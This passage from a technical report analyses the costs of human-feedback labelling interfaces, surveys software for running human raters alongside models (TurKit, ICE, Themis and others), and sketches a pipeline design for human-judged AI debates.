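The DxHF study gives enough information to compare costs roughly. It paid £6 for a session of about half an hour, or about £12 an hour. Suppose a comparison takes 90 seconds on the plain page and 20% longer, or 108 seconds, with DxHF. The cost per correct label is the pay for one label divided by the accuracy.

| | Plain page | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 66.3% |
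| Pay per label | 30p | 36p |
| Pay per correct label | 49p | 54p |
| Votes needed for a majority that is right at least 80% of the time | 13 | 7 |
| Pay for those votes | £3.90 | £2.52 |

DxHF takes more time per correct label than the plain page, because it improves accuracy by a factor of 1.076 but takes 1.2 times as long. The two would take equal time per correct label only if a comparison on the plain page took nearly four minutes, and 95% of DxHF comparisons took less than 200 seconds.

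But cost per correct label is misleading, because nobody knows which labels are correct. Someone flipping a coin would be right half the time and could produce correct labels very cheaply. Labels are useful to the extent that their accuracy exceeds 50%, and DxHF raises this margin from 11.6 to 16.3 percentage points. Seven votes with DxHF are then as useful as 13 on the plain page and cost about a third less. By this measure, DxHF is cheaper whenever a plain comparison takes more than 21 seconds.

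The vote calculation assumes that raters make independent mistakes on equally hard questions, but real raters often make the same mistakes. In the Gemini study, five independent raters who were each right 75.1% of the time would have produced a majority that was right about 90% of the time. The actual majority, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix. Whichever figure is correct, extra votes improve accuracy less than the calculation predicts, and a majority of 13 votes might not reach 80%.

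Extra votes can average out raters' random slips, but they can't correct a mistake that most raters share. A team can therefore choose between a better interface and more votes on cost alone only if the interface just reduces random slips. The published DxHF results don't show whether its interface reduces random slips, shared mistakes or both.

A slower but more accurate interface looks even better when later steps depend on earlier ones. If a process needs four correct answers in a row, it succeeds 14% of the time at the plain page's accuracy and 19% at DxHF's. That is about a third more successes for a fifth more working time. If each step also has to wait several minutes for someone to become available, the extra 18 seconds adds little to the total time.

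Training time can change the result if raters take part only once. Before Kompatscher and colleagues' experiment, people needed half an hour to learn the group page and the ordinary one, longer than the 21 minutes they then spent on each.

### From better labels to better models

Developers collect labels to train models, but almost none of these studies trained a model on its labels. The DxHF experiment ended with the raters' choices, and the Gemini study ended with its raters' verdicts on sentences.

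Kompatscher and colleagues trained robots on their ten participants' preferences. The robots' average score was 1,043 with the group page and 648 with ordinary pairs, and the group page produced the better robot in seven of ten sessions. With so few people, they couldn't rule out chance. The group page also produced many more preferences, so even a clear difference wouldn't have shown that more accurate labels were responsible.

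More accurate labels will probably help, but the size of the benefit is hard to predict. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, so random mistakes partly cancel out. If an interface improves accuracy by a few points only by reducing random mistakes, a developer might get the same model by buying more labels from the plain page. But mistakes that raters share don't cancel out, and the reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

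A direct test wouldn't need a huge budget. Anthropic trained each assistant in its controlled experiment on about 44,000 comparisons. At the assumed speeds and the DxHF study's rate of pay, 44,000 labels would cost about £13,200 with the plain page and £15,840 with DxHF. A team could train one assistant on each set and a third on as many plain labels as £15,840 would buy, then ask experts who hadn't used either page to compare the three assistants. The team would also have to pay for computing, recruitment and the experts' time.

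Such a test would still involve raters working alone. In these interface experiments, no one needed another person's answer for the next step. In amplification, one wrong answer can spread up the tree, so an interface that makes people 10 points more accurate on average could still worsen the final result if they stop catching the AI's mistakes.

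## Software for running people and models together: what exists and what is missing

An interactive pipeline needs software behind the rater's page to save each answer, work out the next step, find someone to do it, and recover if that person closes the browser. Researchers have written software for each of these jobs, but none of the systems below does all of them for a debate with a human judge and then passes the verdict to a training run.

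### How TurKit restarts without asking again

Little, Chilton and colleagues designed *TurKit* to let programmers ask a person a question as easily as they call any other function. One example program asks five people in turn what is fun to see in New York, showing each the earlier ideas. It then pays people to compare the ideas until the list is sorted.

A program like this can run for days. If an ordinary program crashes on the second day, it loses its progress, and starting again means paying for the same answers twice.

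TurKit's solution is a function called "once", which the programmer wraps around every step that costs money. The first time the program reaches each of these steps, TurKit posts the question and saves the answer in a database. After a crash, TurKit reruns the program from the first line and reuses the saved answers, so it gets back to where it stopped without repeating any questions.

When a program needs an answer that hasn't arrived, TurKit deliberately crashes it and reruns it later to check for the answer. Between runs, the researcher can edit the part of the program that hasn't run yet. This lets them post the first step and read what people wrote before deciding what the second step should be.

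This works only if every rerun takes the same path. If a program picks a question at random and a rerun picks a different one, the saved answer no longer matches the question. Users often missed this, so Little and colleagues changed the random number function to repeat its earlier numbers on each rerun. TurKit also stops and warns the user if the saved steps no longer match the program.

The same problem would affect a debate, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose Alice, a model, argues that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the judge asks how long an expedited one takes, and the server restarts. If the program saved the judge's question but not Alice's statement, Alice might argue about the weather instead, and the question would refer to an argument that isn't in the transcript. A debate program therefore has to save the models'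 answers as carefully as the people's.

Rerunning the whole script gets slower as its history grows. Little and colleagues measured this on 20 experiments, which together involved 29,731 pieces of paid work. The largest experiment posted 956 tasks and took 10.6 seconds to rerun, while 99% of tasks took longer than that to come back. If the script had been ten times slower, only 70% of tasks would have taken longer than the rerun. A single debate is far too short for rerunning to cause delays, but a program that managed thousands of debates could be long enough.

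TurKit's voting function saves money by collecting fewer votes, but it can add waiting. It has three people choose between two options, then collects more votes one at a time until one option has three. If each voter is right 80% of the time, it needs 3.6 votes on average instead of five. But it needs a fourth vote 48% of the time and a fifth 15% of the time, and everything that depends on the result has to wait for them. A team with an on-call pool might do better to request all five votes at once.

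TurKit can no longer recruit workers as designed, because Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two other Amazon services that companies use for labelling and human review.

The method has outlasted the marketplace and is now used by workflow engines such as Temporal, which save the result of each step and replay the program after a failure. Companies use these engines for long-running jobs such as processing orders. A team building a debate pipeline now could connect one to the team's own source of judges.

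### Swapping people for models in ICE

Ought ran its early factored cognition experiments with people alone, but later built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool in which either a person or a model can do each step. It released ICE in October 2022 and reported that the tool had been useful in building Elicit, its AI research assistant (Ought, 2022).

In Ought's *Factored Cognition Primer*, a recipe is a program that breaks down a task. A recipe for answering a question about a long report might have one step that finds the relevant paragraphs and another that answers from them. According to Ought's *Interactive Composition Explorer* (ICE, 2022), the same recipe can run with people, language models, or both. A researcher can test a recipe with a model first, fix the obvious faults in an afternoon, then switch to people without rewriting it. ICE also displays every step in a browser,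 which makes it easier to find where an answer went wrong.

The people or models that carry out the steps keep no memory from one step to the next. Ought defines a good recipe as one that gives a good overall answer if a person does each step well in isolation. This design suits factored cognition, but a debate judge should remember the earlier rounds. A recipe could show the judge the whole transcript at every step, but the researcher would have to add a way to bring back the same judge.

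ICE's list of features doesn't include recruiting, paying or scheduling people, so its human mode probably suits a few colleagues better than fifty hired judges. An index of open-source projects recorded a change to ICE's code in April 2025, two and a half years after the project began. At that point, Ought still warned users that any part of the interface might change or disappear.

### Three platforms that connect raters to training

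Another group of tools was built around model training. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) argued in *RLHF-Blender* that a shortage of standard tools was holding back research on different kinds of human feedback. The software's documentation describes a Python library that trains reward models and a separate web interface that collects ratings, comparisons and other feedback. In November 2024 its code page still described it as a preview that might contain bugs or fail to run on some systems.

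*Uni-RLHF*, by Yuan, Hao and colleagues, describes a platform for 32 tasks. The platform works either online or offline (on behaviour recorded earlier) and includes a component that chooses which clips people should compare. The team used it to collect a crowdsourced dataset covering about 15 million steps of behaviour. Each clip contains many steps, so people made far fewer than 15 million judgements.

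The newest of the three, *Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026), is a framework for human feedback outside language models. An agent first explores a game or a simulated robot task without human input. Themis then picks pairs of short clips and uploads them to a website as videos, and training pauses. The researcher opens the videos to participants and sets how many ratings each pair needs. When the ratings are complete, the researcher can inspect them before sending them to retrain the reward model.

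OpenAI's live system lacked that inspection step in 2019, but adding it means stopping the run for each batch. The published settings specify 1,400 comparisons in batches of 128, so a run with human raters would stop 11 times. If each batch took a day, training would be paused for a total of 11 days.

Each new batch also disturbs training. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, the agent's advantage over one trained on the true score sometimes fell sharply, and Chouliaras and colleagues noticed that these falls always seemed to follow retraining of the reward model. They suspect the agent needed time to adapt to the new rewards.

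None of the reported tests involved human raters. In the training tests, a program always chose the clip with the higher game score. In the website tests, up to 1,000 scripted users logged in, watched videos and gave ratings. The site ran on an ordinary desktop computer, and its median response time stayed under a tenth of a second at the busiest point.

This is good evidence that the website can handle a large experiment. Computing is also a very small part of the cost. Chouliaras and colleagues estimate that a rented server big enough for 1,000 users costs 15 to 18 cents an hour, whereas paying 1,000 people $12 each for that hour would cost $12,000.

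Themis deletes ratings from its database after returning them to the training system. This saves space, but researchers studying human judgement would need to keep the ratings and record who gave each one and when.

### Annotation tools, group experiments and the gaps between them

Label Studio and Argilla are open-source tools for labelling text and other data. A team can use them to show raters two answers to a prompt, collect several opinions on each pair and export the results. But they treat each item as a separate job, so a team that needs to send a judge's question to a debater and return the reply to the same judge has to write that loop itself.

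Platforms for live group experiments, by contrast, coordinate several people at once. Empirica holds people in a lobby until enough have arrived to start, and lets the researcher decide what happens if too few arrive. Deliberate Lab, from Google, runs group discussions in which language models can take part alongside people. Social scientists who use these platforms usually want a record of what the group did, so the data goes into a file for analysis rather than a training run.

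The table compares the systems on the functions a human-judged debate would need. Themis represents the three RLHF platforms. "Not described" means the system's published description doesn't mention the function.

| Function | TurKit | ICE | Themis | Label Studio, Argilla | Empirica, Deliberate Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn tasks | Yes, as a program | Yes, as a recipe | No, single comparisons | Conversations can be items to label | Yes |
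| Live model calls | The programmer adds them | Yes | Shows clips of the agent in training | Label Studio can fetch a model's suggestions | Built into Deliberate Lab |
| Matching and timeouts | No live matching | Not described | Not described | No live matching | Yes |
| Saved state | Every answer | A trace of each run | Ratings, until training collects them | Finished labels | The session's data |
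| Rater qualification | Can block chosen workers | Not described | Login only | Left to the team | An entry quiz, if the researcher writes one |
| Quality checks | Votes between steps | A person can inspect each step | The researcher approves ratings | Several opinions per item | Left to the researcher |
| Payment | Through Mechanical Turk, now closed | Not described | Not described | Arranged elsewhere | Through the recruitment site |
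| Link to training code | No | No | Yes | By exporting labels | By exporting data |

Themis has the best link to training but doesn't support turns, which Empirica and Deliberate Lab support without any link to training. A team could combine them and easily export a file of verdicts, but it would be harder to make sure that every verdict is complete, came from someone who followed the current rules, and belongs to the right model.

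### A small design for a human-judged debate

A debate between two AI systems and one human judge needs less software than the table suggests. The debaters are always available, so the software doesn't have to assemble a group. In the version described here, the judge can ask a question after each round and gives a verdict at the end.

The first part is a list of states. Each debate is in exactly one of them, and the program allows only the moves in the last column.

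| State | Who acts | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The AI debaters | When both statements are saved, the debate goes to Waiting |
| Waiting | Nobody | When a qualified judge accepts, it goes to Judging |
| Judging | The judge | A question sends it back to Writing; a verdict sends it to Checking |
| Checking | A researcher or a program | It goes to Released or Rejected |
| Released | The training system | Training may use the verdict |
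| Rejected | Nobody | The record stays, but training can't use it |

These rules prevent a judge from voting before the last statement has arrived, and keep unfinished debates out of the training data. They also make problems easy to find. If 40 debates have been in Waiting all morning, the team needs more judges. If they are stuck in Writing, a model has probably stopped responding.

Debates in the Waiting state go into a durable queue, a list that the program keeps in a database rather than in memory, so a restart doesn't empty it. A judge who accepts a debate reserves it for, say, 20 minutes, and the page extends the reservation while the judge is active. If the reservation runs out, the debate goes back into the queue, so a judge who closes their laptop doesn't hold it forever.

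Each loan also has its own number, and the program accepts a verdict only if it comes with the current number. Otherwise, a judge who comes back after an hour could overwrite the verdict of the person who took over. The number also lets the program recognise the second submission from a double click as a copy of the first.

The program needs a separate rule for judges who leave during a debate. After each question, it should offer the debate to the same judge first, because anyone else would have to read it from the beginning. If that judge doesn't return within a few minutes, a replacement can either read the saved transcript and continue or restart the debate with new statements. The team should choose between these options before the experiment begins and mark every debate in which the judge was replaced.

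Discarding the abandoned debates can make the rules look better than they are, though it would be simpler. Suppose 80 of 100 debates are clear and judges get 80% of them right, while the other 20 are confusing and judges get half of them right. Overall accuracy is 74%. If judges abandon half of the confusing debates and the team drops those, then without any improvement in judging, accuracy on the remaining 90 rises to 77%.

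Instructions need version numbers. A debate that starts under version 3 should finish under version 3, even if a researcher publishes version 4 while the judge is reading. Otherwise some judges would learn one set of rules and apply another, and nobody could separate the results later. Teams will need to change their instructions, and version numbers let them see which verdicts still count after a change.

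The program also keeps a log that it adds to but never edits. For each judgement, it records the judge's anonymous identifier, the versions of the instructions and the page, the start and finish times, and the exact versions of both debaters with their prompts and settings. If training updates Bob on Tuesday and a verdict on Monday's Bob arrives on Wednesday, the program should record Monday's version with the verdict so that the team can decide whether it is too old to use. If someone finds a bug a month later, the team can use the log to find the affected labels instead of throwing out all of them.

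Before hiring anyone, the team should run the whole pipeline with simulated judges. A script that votes at random is enough, provided it also does the awkward things people do, such as closing the page halfway, opening the same debate in two tabs, submitting twice, or coming back after the loan has expired. If 5% of judges do something that breaks the software, a pilot with ten people has only a 40% chance of revealing it, while a hundred simulated sessions with the same 5% rate have a 99% chance.

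Testing with scripts can't show whether the instructions make sense, so the researchers should then judge a few debates themselves. TurKit's users similarly completed their own tasks in Mechanical Turk's free test area before paying workers to do them. They then cleared the database so the practice answers couldn't mix with real ones. A debate pipeline should keep its test data separate for the same reason.

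Finally, verdicts stay in Checking until they pass. The checks might include debates with known answers, a minimum reading time and a researcher's look at a sample. The training system can read only released verdicts, which keeps a careless judge's work out of the reward model. Training can continue on older labels in the meantime, whereas with Themis it has to stop.

These checks can't protect the debate, because a judge's question has to reach the debaters straight away. If the judge asks a silly question in round one, the rest of the debate builds on it. The team can reject the finished debate, but only after paying for every step, so it makes sense to test judges on recorded debates before they start.

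The design leaves out recruitment and payment, which a panel or vendor can handle. The software should still send the panel or vendor an accurate record of the time each judge spent, including time on debates abandoned because of a software fault.

### Why teams keep building their own

Most of this design is old. The small library *turkflow* lets programmers post tasks to Mechanical Turk, wait for the results and use them in a program. Its author, filkry, says it "ended up being an accidental re-implementation of TurKit".

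The same seems to happen with larger platforms. Chouliaras and colleagues compare Themis with five earlier projects and conclude that the others lack the tools for experiments across fields. The comparison omits RLHF-Blender and Uni-RLHF, even though both had already connected a rating website to reward learning.

Some of this is reasonable because the tasks differ. The six interfaces that Shi compares have little in common beyond the choice at the end. One takes answers from the arrow keys, while another lets people draw a loop around a cluster of points. Shi adds that raters who compare two pieces of code may need to run them. Learning to use a shared page that could do all of this would be harder than writing a new page.

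Protocols also change during research, as Ought's did. TurKit handled such changes unusually well because its design did not depend on what people were doing.

Maintenance is probably a bigger problem. Researchers get credit for the paper that introduces a tool, not for maintaining it afterwards. NYUCCL's *psiTurk*, a platform for running behavioural experiments on Mechanical Turk, went through 39 releases, but an index of scientific software lists it with 69 open issues and no code changes for almost two years. A mirror of Yuan and colleagues' platform code shows two commits (saved sets of changes), which suggests that they published the finished code and either developed it elsewhere or did not develop it further.

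Even finished code needs maintenance when the services it depends on change. The closure of Mechanical Turk affects TurKit, turkflow and psiTurk. Themis avoids relying on one marketplace, but researchers who install it have to set up four outside services, for network access, user accounts, video storage and email. If any of these changes its terms or shuts down, someone has to replace it.

The largest AI labs have engineers to build this software but little reason to publish it. Much of it would be useless outside the lab that built it, even if it were free, because it connects to private models and training code.

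People do reuse some of this software. Little and colleagues describe two people outside their group who ran experiments with TurKit, one for a thesis on decisions made in sequence and one to study how people sort and compare images. MIT Technology Review (2010) reports that TurKit was also the basis for Soylent, a word-processor add-on that sends writing tasks to people online. Programmers have made 139 copies of psiTurk's code to work on. One version of Yuan and colleagues' platform lists Thomas Frank as an additional contributor.

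By contrast, jankomp's visualization interface for RLHF has no public copies. It appears to be the code behind the page for comparing whole groups of robot clips. Copies are a poor measure of use, since a researcher can run a program without copying it publicly. Still, the tools that were copied more did a narrow job that many experiments share, while the groupwise page was built for one kind of task.

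That suggests a funder should pay for the states, queue, log and simulated judges, and let each team build its own page. Maintenance wouldn't cost much. One day a week from an engineer, at an assumed $200,000 a year, comes to $40,000, or 8% of the typical vendor contract that Lambert describes. The funder would have to keep paying after the first release, when research grants tend to end.

### What coding agents change

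Coding agents can now write the kind of simple page that researchers interviewed in 2022 had to improvise, and change it when the experiment changes. This weakens one argument for shared software.

How much time this saves over a whole project is uncertain. No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have timed teams building a human feedback interface with and without an agent. Such a study would do better to measure the time until the first usable judgement, because a page that looks finished may still lose answers when two people use it at once.

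The 2022 interviews give a rough idea of the most time an agent could save by building the interface faster. One researcher spent a month, or about 20 working days, preparing raters and instructions. Suppose the same project also needed 10 days to build the interface and 5 days of waiting for test batches. An agent that cut the building to one day would shorten the project from 35 days to 26, and one that built the interface instantly would save only one more day.

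Agents could also shorten some of the other work by drafting instructions, suggesting quality-check examples and pointing out ambiguous wording before raters see it. The researcher still has to decide what counts as a good answer.

Testing also matters more when code is easy to produce. An agent can easily write a queue that works in a demonstration but gives the same debate to two judges when many are working at once. A shared set of simulated judges that the agent could run after every change would catch many such faults. But an agent that writes both the queue and the tests may overlook the same problem in both, so teams should add cases from real projects, such as the Chorus worker who filled the shared notes with dozens of copies of one letter.

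An agent can't make judges read debates faster or bring them back from a break. It also can't sign the vendor's contract or persuade the vendor to keep the same people for next month's experiment. Better software could save days for a team that already has judges ready to start, but a team without judges would finish its website sooner and still have to wait for them.
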